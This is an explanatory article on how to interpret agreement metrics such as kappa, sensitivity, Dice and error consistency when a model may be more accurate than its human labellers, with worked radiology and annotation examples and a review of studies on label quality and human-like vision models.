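# How to read human-model agreement when the model may be better at the task than people

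## What agreement metrics measure

Human-model agreement is the extent to which a machine learning model and people give the same answers about the same items. Measuring it is one of the most common ways to evaluate a model. Developers compare a program's X-ray readings with those of radiologists, a program's emotion labels for sentences with those of paid annotators, and a language model's exam answers with an expert's answer key. An agreement metric is a number that shows how often, or how closely, the model's outputs match the human judgements. The labels that developers score a model against are its reference standard, usually called "ground truth" in machine learning papers, whatever their source.

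That name suggests that the labels are correct, but people make mistakes. When a model is much worse than the people who labelled the data, their mistakes matter little, since most disagreements will be the model's errors. Once the model may be better than they are, agreement with their labels is no longer a reliable measure of accuracy. Accuracy is the share of cases in which a label matches the true label, meaning the actual state of the case. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, note that many benchmarks have confounded agreement with accuracy. Often nobody observes the true label, so people can compute only agreement.

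### Two hundred scans

Suppose a radiologist and a model each read the same 200 scans and mark every scan as positive (disease present) or negative. The numbers here are invented.

| | Radiologist: positive | Radiologist: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Model: negative | 10 | 150 | 160 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The simplest agreement metric is raw agreement, the share of cases in which the two labels match. Here it is (20 + 150) / 200 = 0.85.

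Some of those matches would occur even if neither reader looked at the scans. The radiologist marks 15% of scans as positive and the model marks 20%. If both handed out their labels at random at these rates, they would both mark a scan positive in 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of cases, and both mark it negative in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. Chance agreement is therefore 0.71. Cohen's kappa, a widely used correction for this, is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible beyond chance:

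κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The correction for chance depends heavily on how common positive labels are. If both readers had marked half the scans as positive and still matched in 85% of cases, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.70. For labels that have an order, such as negative, uncertain and positive, researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which a two-step disagreement lowers the score more than a one-step disagreement.

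Medical papers more often give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it clears. Both require someone to decide which cases are truly positive, and papers very often use the radiologist's labels for this. Against those labels, the model's sensitivity is 20/30, or 67%, and its specificity is 150/170, or 88%. Only 20 of its 40 positive calls match the radiologist's, so its precision is 50%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, is 0.57. Someone who read only these figures would conclude that the model misses a third of the positive cases and that half of its positive calls are wrong.

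Now suppose the hospital follows up the 30 patients on whom the two readers differed. Of the 20 patients whom only the model had flagged, 12 turn out to be ill, and of the 10 whom only the radiologist had flagged, 3 do. If the 170 agreed labels are all correct, the model was right on 170 + 12 + 7 = 189 scans and the radiologist on 170 + 8 + 3 = 181.

| | Model against radiologist | Model against follow-up | Radiologist against follow-up |
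|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases matched | 85% | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 91% | 66% |
| Specificity | 88% | 95% | 96% |

The model is more accurate than the radiologist, mainly because it finds disease that the radiologist missed. Kappa is still 0.48 because it depends only on the four counts in the first table, which the follow-up didn't change. It would also be 0.48 if the follow-up had favored the radiologist. If 3 of the 20 patients only the model called positive had been ill, and 8 of the 10 only the radiologist called positive, the model's accuracy would have been 87.5% and the radiologist's 97.5%. A disagreement lowers kappa by the same amount whether the model has found missed disease or made a mistake, and telling which requires information from outside the table.

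Requiring every agreed label to be correct is a strong condition. The two readers may both have missed disease in some of the 150 scans they called negative. Correlated errors like these would lower both accuracies without changing the disagreements.

### Outlines and rankings

When a model outlines a tumour instead of answering yes or no, developers usually measure how far its region overlaps with the one a person drew. The Dice score is twice the area of the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas. Intersection over union is the area of the overlap divided by the area that at least one outline covers. If a radiologist's outline holds 30 pixels, the model's holds 40, and they share 20, then Dice is 40/70 = 0.57 and intersection over union is 20/50 = 0.40. Dice is the F1 score applied to pixels, so it gives the same 0.57 as in the scan example. If the tumour extends beyond the radiologist's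 line, the extra pixels that the model correctly includes lower both scores.

Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items, such as a model's and a doctor's rankings of scans by severity. Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of items that both lists put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Both coefficients run from −1 to 1. If two lists of four items differ only in the order of the top two, Spearman's coefficient is 0.80 and Kendall's is 0.67.

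*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) uses rank correlation to compare automatic measures of image quality with human ratings. Five radiologists and radiographers rated 1,571 altered chest X-rays by how usable they were for diagnosis. The best automatic measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the average rating, while the widely used peak signal-to-noise ratio had 0.52. Correlations between individual raters ranged from 0.34 to 0.74, so a correlation with "expert judgement" depends a good deal on which experts took part and on whether their ratings are averaged first.

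### Where the reference standard comes from

The labels in a reference standard can come from people who judge the same input as the model, from people who have more information than the model, or from an outcome. The same score means something different in each case.

The cheapest arrangement is to have annotators judge the same image or sentence that the model will get. A rule then combines their answers, or a senior reader settles the differences (adjudication). The rule can affect the labels more than one might expect. Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with 28 categories of emotion. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" and each gave a different answer. The consensus dataset kept only tags that at least two people had chosen, which left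 "approval", a tag that three of the five had not picked. A language model trained on the consensus labels reached an F1 score of 0.46 and matched them better than 87% of the annotators did. Kucharski argues that the model had at best learned the researchers' rule for combining answers, so a headline that a model beats most humans may reflect nothing more than that.

A radiologist writing a report during routine care usually has information that a model given only the image lacks, such as why the patient came in and some of their history. A disagreement between the report and the model may therefore come from this missing information rather than from the model misreading the image. Radiologists also write reports to guide treatment, so they may leave out visible findings that don't affect it.

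An outcome label comes from something other than a judgement of the input, such as a laboratory measurement or a later diagnosis of cancer, so both the person and the model can be scored against it. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes one of the earliest examples. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a method for predicting which prisoners in Illinois would violate parole. He scored 21 facts about each man, such as his age and whether he had held a job, as 0 or 1 and added them up. He then compared this sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men.

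| | Correct when predicting no violation | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's sum | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum gave a prediction for every man. Burgess could not have learned any of this if he had scored his method by its agreement with the psychiatrists. But outcome labels arrive late and exist only for the cases that somebody followed up. In the invented example above, the hospital checked only 30 of the 200 patients.

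### The same X-rays under different labels

Chest X-rays are a useful test of how much the source of the labels matters, because developers use labels from images and labels from reports for the same task. Fytas and colleagues collected 650 X-rays with their reports from Cambridge University Hospitals. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the report or the patient's history, and a senior radiologist resolved their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images.

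Across 12 kinds of abnormality, the image labels contained 794 positives, of which 469 (59%) were negative in the reports. The reports yielded 618 positives, of which 245 (40%) were negative in the image labels. The direction of the mismatch varied with the condition. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three quarters of the positives from the images were not positive in the reports. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, 63% of the positives from the reports were not positive in the images. The senior radiologist attributed many of the differences to the missing patient history. Without it, a reader may record a vague "lung opacity" where a colleague who knows the patient has a fever would write "consolidation".

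Agreement between the labellers did not show which labels were right. When the two consultants labelled reports, their kappa ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the four most common findings. When they labelled images, it ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Consolidation had the highest kappa between the two report readers, at 0.94, but the lowest between report labels and image labels, at about 0.22. Two people can extract the same label from a report almost every time even if that label differs from what a radiologist sees in the image.

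Fytas and colleagues then ranked a range of models under each set of labels by area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one. For atelectasis, the model ranked first under the report labels came ninth under the image labels. For consolidation, the model ranked first under the image labels came thirteenth under the report labels. A hospital choosing a system for either condition could end up with a different product depending on which labels the evaluators used.

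The two rankings were nearly the same for pleural effusion, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.96, and one model stayed on top when the researchers averaged over all four findings. Some of the reshuffling elsewhere probably comes from models with scores so close that a small change could reorder them. It would also be a mistake to treat either set of labels as the true one. The image labels record what a radiologist can see in the picture alone, and the report labels record an interpretation in context. Classifiers outscored radiologists on image-based labels in some earlier studies, and Fytas and colleagues raise the possibility that those results reflect a match with one labelling convention more than any clinical advantage. Labels can also differ between sections of the same report. On a second set of X-rays, from the public collection MIMIC-CXR, the researchers labelled each report's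 findings and impression sections separately, and the average kappa between the two sections, written by the same author, was 0.31.

In most public datasets there is a further step, in which software rather than a person turns the report into labels. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, asked two board-certified radiologists to check these labels on 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, another large public collection. Each set had 20 images for each of six labels. The two radiologists agreed with the dataset's label on 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR images, and on 49% and 50% of the CheXpert images. For the lung cancer label in MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 15% and 30%.

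In most of the disputed cases the original report supported the radiologists, so much of the disagreement came from the software's errors. In one example the radiologist had written that there was no definite consolidation to suggest pneumonia, and the software had recorded pneumonia. The sample held equal numbers of common and rare labels, so these percentages are not the error rates of the whole collections. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard the images are to read. A model that matched either radiologist perfectly on these images would score below 60% against the public labels, and a model that scored far higher would have to be reproducing the software's mistakes.

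### Clinical and statistical prediction

People suspected that formulas might outdo experts long before machine learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the predictions of trained clinicians and statistical rules when both had the same data and there were few possible answers. The rules were seldom worse and often much better. Recht reports that a later analysis of 136 such comparisons found the formula clearly ahead in 46%, the two about equal in 48%, and the clinician clearly ahead in fewer than 6%. Recht also thinks the contest is close to rigged, since a rule built to be right on average will tend to win when predictions are scored by averages, and a clinician who notices the rare exception gets little credit. Meehl's rules were fitted to outcomes, but Goldberg (1970) showed in *Man versus Model of Man* that a formula fitted only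 to a judge's own answers could still beat that judge. In his data, 29 clinical psychologists had used personality questionnaires to rate 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to that psychologist's ratings, then compared both with the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist it imitated, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

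The gain is small, but its cause matters for interpreting agreement scores. A psychologist's ratings combine a consistent policy with noise from tiredness, boredom or distraction, so the same questionnaire can get different ratings on different days. The fitted formula keeps the policy but drops the noise, along with any valid judgement that a weighted sum cannot express. Goldberg derived an equation for the balance between these two effects. In his data, removing the noise raised the average correlation by about 0.07, and losing the valid judgement lowered it by a little under 0.05.

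Goldberg fitted each formula only to agree with its psychologist, but where the two differed, the formula was on balance more accurate. An agreement score would have counted every one of those differences as an error by the formula. The formulas did better because they removed noise from the psychologists' ratings, not because they used information in the questionnaires that the psychologists had overlooked. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed much of the same noise and did better than the typical formula, with a correlation of 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average did not improve accuracy further. A model can therefore be more accurate than the person who labelled its training data simply because it is more consistent.

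## When human judgement is the standard and when it is only evidence

Whether a model can be right when people are wrong depends on what makes an answer right. Goldberg could show that his formulas beat the psychologists because he had a diagnosis for each patient to check both against. A formula that labelled remarks as rude could not be tested this way, because it could be checked only against how the remarks strike people.

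### Three kinds of task

In some tasks, people's judgement determines the right answer. A remark is rude if listeners generally take it as rude, and in a test of preference, the better of two replies is the one people prefer. In other tasks, a convention defines the answer. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 by written criteria, mainly bony spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and those criteria define each grade. In matters of fact, such as whether a patient has a tumour or what shape a protein has, the answer doesn't depend on judgement or convention.

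One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether everyone could be wrong. If every listener finds a remark rude, they can't all be wrong. All the radiologists in a hospital could misgrade a knee, but someone with the written criteria could show them the mistake. A patient's doctors could all miss a tumour even if they followed every rule they had.

For a matter of judgement, the claim that a model understands a task better than people do can only mean that it predicts people's reactions better than a single person does. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, showed people three images at a time and asked which was the odd one out. When the images came from very different categories, one participant's choice matched the majority of the others 62% of the time, while models trained to imitate human choices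 matched the majority 66% to 69% of the time. The models predicted the majority's choice better than a typical participant did, but their answers could not have shown that the majority was mistaken.

When a label is defined by convention, a model can be better than people only by applying the written criteria more accurately or more consistently. A knee that meets the criteria for grade 3 is grade 3, so a model that grades it 2 is wrong. When the label is a matter of fact, a model could be more accurate than every living expert by using a pattern that none of them has noticed.

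Knee X-rays become a harder case when doctors use the grade as a guide to pain, because some patients with badly worn joints feel little pain and some with a low grade feel a great deal. The grade is a convention, but only the patient can say whether the knee hurts, so the radiologist's reading is only evidence about pain. Researchers trained one model on patients' own reports of pain, and its predictions departed from the grade. This doesn't mean it misgraded the knees, because it was predicting pain rather than the grade.

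Diagnoses that rest on expert consensus are also hard to classify, because the experts may be agreeing on a definition or on a fact about a patient. A committee of psychiatrists defines major depression by a list of nine symptoms, of which a patient must have at least five over the same two weeks. Whether a patient meets that definition is a matter of convention. A model could still find that some patients with four symptoms fare just like those with five. That would be a reason for the committee to change its definition, but it would not make the earlier diagnoses wrong. In other cases a panel of doctors votes on a fact about an individual patient, such as whether a heart attack caused a death, and an autopsy could show that the panel was wrong.

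Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that every reference standard is a human construction, even when the labels come from instruments. One catalogue of new craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images from before and after the impact, so equally new craters without an earlier image were probably labelled as not fresh. A widely used mushroom dataset includes species of unknown edibility in its poisonous class, so a model that correctly called one of them edible would be marked wrong.

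These are good reasons to ask how someone made the labels, but they don't make the facts a matter of convention. Each crater has an age, whatever definition the catalogue used, and otherwise it would make no sense to say that the catalogue left out some fresh craters. In both examples the labels follow a convention but their users care about a fact, so a model can be right about the fact and still score badly.

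### The argument from expert authority

People who score models against experts often rely on an argument that they don't spell out:

1. Experts know the task better than anyone else.
2. Their judgement tracks the truth.
3. A model that departs from their judgement is therefore probably wrong.

For matters of judgement, premise 2 is true almost by definition if the "experts" are the right people. If the question is whether teenagers find a joke offensive, teenagers are the authorities, and a linguist's opinion is only evidence of what teenagers think. For conventions, premise 1 is strong because specialists wrote the criteria and train each other to use them. Premise 2 depends on how reliably those specialists apply the criteria.

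For matters of fact, both premises need evidence, and they can hold for one finding but not for another. Högberg and colleagues describe two assumptions that make premise 2 look safer than it is. One treats the expert as an oracle who is always right, and the other as a sensor that records what is there without interpreting it. Neither assumption fits radiologists, who disagree with each other and may read the same image differently on another day. The two consultants at Cambridge agreed so little about atelectasis on X-rays that they cannot both have been close to the truth.

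Even if both premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the model being less accurate than the expert overall. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the model is wrong in most of the disagreements only if it is less accurate overall. If "anyone else" in premise 1 includes the model, the premise assumes what the argument is supposed to establish, and if it includes only other people, the premise has no bearing on how good the model is.

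The argument is still a reasonable default for a new model, but it becomes unreliable when developers hope the model will outperform specialists. Högberg and colleagues call it a conundrum that researchers use human labels to train and test systems meant to surpass the people who supplied them.

### Measuring likeness instead of correctness

Some researchers want to know how closely a model resembles people, whoever is right. A scientist who uses a neural network to study human vision, for example, wants it to fail where people fail. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency for this purpose. It is Cohen's kappa again, but computed on whether each party got each item right, not on the labels themselves:

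error consistency = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of items that both parties get right or both get wrong, and c_exp is the share we would expect if their mistakes were independent. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Suppose a person and a model each say whether 100 photographs show a bird, and each is right on 80. The agreement expected if their mistakes are independent is c_exp = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and the score depends on how many photographs both get wrong.

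| Photographs that both get wrong | Photographs that both get right | c_obs | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

Error consistency adds information to accuracy, which is 80% in every row. It also differs from ordinary kappa. In the invented example of 200 scans, the radiologist and the model have a kappa of 0.48 on their labels but an error consistency of −0.07, because they made no mistakes in common. Researchers can compute error consistency only where they know the true labels.

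Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen image classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Error consistency averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the brain. They concluded that people and the networks probably used very different strategies. They also noted that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since two different methods can fail on the same pictures.

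The score is harder to interpret when the two accuracies differ. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when accuracies are equal, error consistency is the share of responses one party would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce the result, so a score of 0.50 corresponds to copying half. But if the model is always right, c_obs and c_exp both equal the person's accuracy, and the score is 0 whichever errors the person makes. A model that is better than people can therefore look less human because it makes fewer mistakes. The estimates are also noisy. In the paper's simulations, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials, and many published rankings of models by likeness to people were too uncertain to separate models ranked next to each other.

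*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes of objects that ten people had also tried to recognise. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those made errors that were as consistent with people's errors as people's were with each other. A model can therefore be more accurate than people and still make human-like errors, as Claude Opus 4.6 and the three others did.

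Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, made a model more human-like by blurring its input. On a large set of distorted images, blurring raised the model's average error consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, while its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the human average. The people had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, and the blur roughly matches the detail that human vision picks up in that time, so the model became more like people who had only glimpsed the images.

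Wolff and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is fundamental, because a model with superhuman accuracy must use features that people don't. Their blurring experiment fits that explanation, but Goldberg's formulas are a counterexample to the general claim, because they outperformed the psychologists only by being more consistent.

### Training models to use human-like features

Other measures of likeness compare how people and models arrive at an answer. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) used data from an online game in which players had marked the parts of nearly 200,000 images that mattered for recognising the object. For each of 84 networks, the researchers computed how strongly each pixel affected the output and correlated this map with the players' map. They divided the result by the correlation between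 two halves of the players, so 100% would mean that a network was as much like people as people were like each other.

The most human-like network scored only 38% on likeness, and among networks more accurate than that one, likeness tended to fall as accuracy rose. The most accurate network classified 85.8% of images correctly and scored 22% on likeness. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a newer type of network. Larger models and longer training improved classification but reduced the match with human perception.

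But the trade-off is not inevitable. Fel and colleagues retrained several networks with an added penalty for differences between the network's map and the players' map. These networks became more human-like and more accurate than the same designs trained only to classify. The human maps seem to have contained useful information that the networks had not learned from ordinary training.

Muttenthaler and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They had found that vision models capture fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, better than broad ones. One model represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. The researchers first adjusted a large model to reproduce people's odd-one-out choices, including how sure people were. They then used it to generate judgements for a much larger set of images, and trained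 other models to match those judgements. After this training, the models represented lizards as closer to other animals. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn new categories from a single example each. It also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

### Is likeness worth a loss of accuracy?

In those two projects, the more human-like models also performed better, so nobody had to choose between likeness and performance. The choice is harder when the less human-like model is more accurate.

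There are good reasons to want a model to judge as people do. Somebody who relies on a model has to know when to distrust it. If it fails mostly on dark, blurred or half-hidden objects, the user can tell from the picture which answers to check. The user can't do that if the model sometimes fails on clear pictures. Fel and colleagues expect human-like models to be easier to predict and interpret, and less likely to rely on shortcuts. The training by Muttenthaler and colleagues also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. On the broadest comparisons, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from below 0.2 to about 0.5. A model whose uncertainty is high where people hesitate could pass those cases to a person. The results on misleading photographs suggest that human-like categories may also help a model in unfamiliar conditions.

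The evidence that human-model agreement makes oversight easier is mixed, though. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant correlation between how far a model relied on the same image regions as people and how interpretable its internal features were. Organising images into the same broad categories as people seemed to matter more.

However, nobody catches a mistake that the model shares with its overseer. In the bird photograph example, if the person and the model are both wrong on 12 photographs, the person checking the model's answers can notice at most 8 of its 20 mistakes. If they are both wrong on only 4, the person can notice up to 16. Geirhos and colleagues used the same reasoning to doubt the value of combining several similar networks, since a group of models gains most when its members make different mistakes. Error consistency somewhat overstates the danger when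 there are many possible answers. If the person calls a cat a dog and the model calls it a chair, that counts as a shared error, even though the person would notice that the answers differ.

This dispute is partly about different kinds of likeness. The benefits come mostly from human-like categories and human-like doubt, while the danger comes from a model giving the same wrong answers as people with the same confidence. An ideal assistant would have the human-like categories and doubt without the shared confident errors, but nobody has shown how far these can be separated. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves warn that human judgement has flaws and that perfect alignment with it may not be desirable. A step like blurring makes a model more human-like by discarding information it was using correctly. A hospital would have little reason to accept that when the question is factual, such as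 whether a patient has a tumour, but it is an improvement for a scientist who wants to model human vision.

### When competent people differ

All of these measures are harder to apply when people disagree with each other. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term human label variation for differences between annotators that are plausible and not errors. She accepts that a single correct label makes sense for a question like whether an image contains a bird, where people nearly always agree. But two careful people can disagree about whether a comment is toxic without either being mistaken, and a majority vote hides this disagreement. In such cases, the whole distribution of answers may be the better reference.

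Suppose 60% of people find a remark rude and 40% don't. Total variation distance is a simple way to compare a model's probabilities with these shares. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between them.

| | Rude | Not rude | Matches the majority? | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0 |
| Model B | 100% | 0% | Yes | 0.40 |
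| Model C | 45% | 55% | No | 0.15 |

Models A and B are equally good and C is wrong when we score them against the majority label. But C is much closer than B to the distribution of people's labels.

Some disagreement does come from carelessness, and a distribution that includes mistakes is a poor standard. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real differences in judgement. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. They wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In 37.6% of the pairs, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it. Removing those labels reduced the average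 number of different labels per pair from about 1.8 to 1.5, so much of the variation was not carelessness.

The line between error and variation was not always clear. In one text, the price of a newspaper insert was as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the annotators had to say whether it could cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own reason for the label. Two others, who had chosen different labels, accepted that reason. The label was an error by the study's definition, although a vote of the other annotators would have kept it.

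Disagreement does not always come from missing information or doubt. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) gave five people the same task, first with a written caption and then with the photograph it described. The photograph reduced disagreement on 63 of 225 items and increased it on 85, with no clear change overall. When the five split three to two, their average confidence was still about 4.7 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they were unanimous.

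Variation in people's labels also distorts ordinary agreement scores. In *Beyond Correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's labels with people's on a similar set of sentence pairs. Overall, the model agreed with the human majority slightly better than people agreed with each other, with chance-corrected scores of 0.74 and 0.72. On the pairs where people were unanimous, the model scored 0.85 and people scored 1.00. The researchers conclude that noisy items made the model seem closer to human performance than it was. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, even a random label will agree with one of them. However, choosing unanimous items guarantees the people a perfect score, and a new annotator would probably have scored below 1.00 too.

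Estimating a distribution takes more raters than finding a majority. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) reports simulations with data on toxic comments and other subjective questions. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable comparisons often needed more than ten. The paper recommends spending a limited budget on more items when the score is against the majority label, and on more raters per item when the score reflects the range of opinion.

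For matters of fact, a distribution of opinions is still only evidence. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that models should learn from the full spread of human answers, and gives the example of an unclear photograph that people might reasonably label as a cat or a dog. A model with only the information people could use should perhaps be unsure too. But the animal was one or the other, and if the model correctly identifies a cat from a detail that people overlook, matching their uncertainty would make it worse. Similarly, when three radiologists see a tumour and two don't, their disagreement is a reason to look again, but the patient either has a tumour or doesn't.

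## What agreement with imperfect people says about accuracy

On a question of fact, such as whether a patient has a tumour, a model's agreement with people depends on how often the people are right, how often the model is right, and whether both tend to be wrong about the same cases. Usually nobody knows any of these, so it helps to start by assuming values for them and working out the agreement score that would follow.

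### The agreement formula

Suppose a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly in a share h of cases and a model does so in a share m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the model is no more likely to be wrong on a case because the person was. With only two labels, two wrong answers are always the same answer, so the share of matching labels is the sum used earlier for error consistency, the cases both get right plus the cases both get wrong:

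agreement = hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)

The table applies this to a person who is right 85% of the time. The last row drops the assumption of independence.

| Compared with the person | Accuracy | Agreement with the person |
|---|---|---|
| A second person, independent errors | 85% | 74.5% |
| A good model, independent errors | 95% | 81.5% |
| A perfect model | 100% | 85% |
| A model that copies every mistake | 85% | 100% |

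The copying model is the least accurate of the three, but it has the highest agreement because it shares the person's mistakes. Agreement can therefore rank models in the wrong order. If every model's errors were independent of the person's, agreement would rise by 0.7 percentage points for each percentage point of accuracy, and the ranking would be correct.

A model can raise its agreement score by sharing only some of a person's mistakes. Suppose a model is right on 88% of cases and makes mistakes only where the person makes them too. It agrees with the person on the 85% of cases that both get right and the 12% that both get wrong, or 97% in total. The model that is right on 95% of cases has an agreement score 15.5 points lower.

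Whatever the pattern of errors, agreement can be no higher than the person's accuracy plus the share of cases that both get wrong. If the person is right 85% of the time and a model agrees with them 97% of the time, both must be wrong on at least 12% of cases. Very high agreement with people known to be fallible is therefore evidence that the model has learned their mistakes.

The good model is right and the person wrong in 0.95 × 0.15 = 14.25% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.85 × 0.05 = 4.25%. They therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the model is right in 14.25 / 18.5 = 77% of those. Scoring the model against the person's labels would treat every disagreement as a model error, giving an error rate of 18.5%, more than three times the real rate of 5%.

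### When the condition is rare

The 77% figure is an average over all disagreements, and it can mislead people about a particular kind of disagreement. Suppose 1% of the people in a screening programme are ill. A model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and a human reader has 70% and 96%, so the model is better on both. If their errors are independent among the ill and among the healthy, 100,000 people divide as follows.

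| | Ill | Healthy | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raise an alarm | 630 | 79 | 89% |
| Only the model raises an alarm | 270 | 1,901 | 12% |
| Only the human raises an alarm | 70 | 3,881 | 98% |
| Neither raises an alarm | 30 | 93,139 | 99.97% |

Only about 12% of the alarms that the model raises alone are correct. Of every 100,000 people, 99,000 are healthy, so even a 2% false alarm rate produces 1,980 false alarms, and the human clears nearly all of those people. But when the model clears someone the human flags, it is right about 98% of the time. Across both kinds of disagreement, the model is right in 68% of cases.

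Checking only one kind of disagreement can't show whether the model or the human is more accurate. Seven out of eight of the cases that only the model flagged were false alarms, so someone who checked just those might conclude that the human was the better reader. But the model would seem almost infallible to someone who checked just the cases that only the human flagged.

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of people who are ill. An alarm from this model alone multiplies the odds of illness by (0.90 × 0.30) / (0.02 × 0.96), or about 14, so the same two readers would produce very different results in a clinic where more patients are ill.

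| Base rate | Model's lone alarms that are right | Model's lone all-clears that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 83% |
| 30% | 86% | 57% |

A lone alarm from the model may be worth following up even if it is probably wrong. In the screening programme, it raises a person's chance of being ill from 1% to 12%, while a lone alarm from the human raises it to less than 2%. Shared mistakes would change these figures. If the human misses mostly barely visible tumours, the model will probably miss many of them too, and fewer than 270 of its lone alarms will be correct. If both readers mistake the same harmless shadows for tumours, the model will raise fewer false alarms alone. Screening programmes can measure what share of the model's lone alarms are correct by following up the people whom only the model flagged.

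### Is human agreement a ceiling?

Researchers have often claimed that a model can't agree with people more than people agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found the claim in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of a well-known textbook. In 2015, researchers paid for a new set of human ratings of word similarity partly because models had reached this supposed ceiling on the older sets.

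The formula shows that the claim is false. Two people who are each right 85% of the time agree on 74.5% of cases, while the good model agrees with either of them on 81.5%. A model whose errors are independent of a person's can agree with that person at most as often as the person is right, here 85%, but a model that shares the person's errors can reach 100%.

An earlier review had found 20 real systems that agreed with annotators better than the annotators agreed with each other. Richie and colleagues added simulations to show why. Two simulated annotators were more likely to label an item positive when a single measured quantity was higher. Each labelled half of the training data, and the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the combined labels. On new items, the model's average F1 score against each annotator was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. On borderline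 items, the annotators chose almost at random but the model always gave the more likely label, an advantage that Goldberg's formulas also had over his psychologists.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation harder for the model. They gave the two annotators different thresholds for calling an item positive, varied how random their answers were, and hid from the model a second quantity that the annotators used. The model's score still exceeded the agreement between annotators in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped the model because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It fell short mainly when the hidden quantity mattered a lot or when the researchers added randomness to the model's answers. Older models lacked much of the information that people used, which may be why human agreement looked like a ceiling for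 so long. In the simulations, agreement between annotators also predicted the model's score (r = 0.48), so low human agreement is a reason to expect low scores even though it doesn't limit them.

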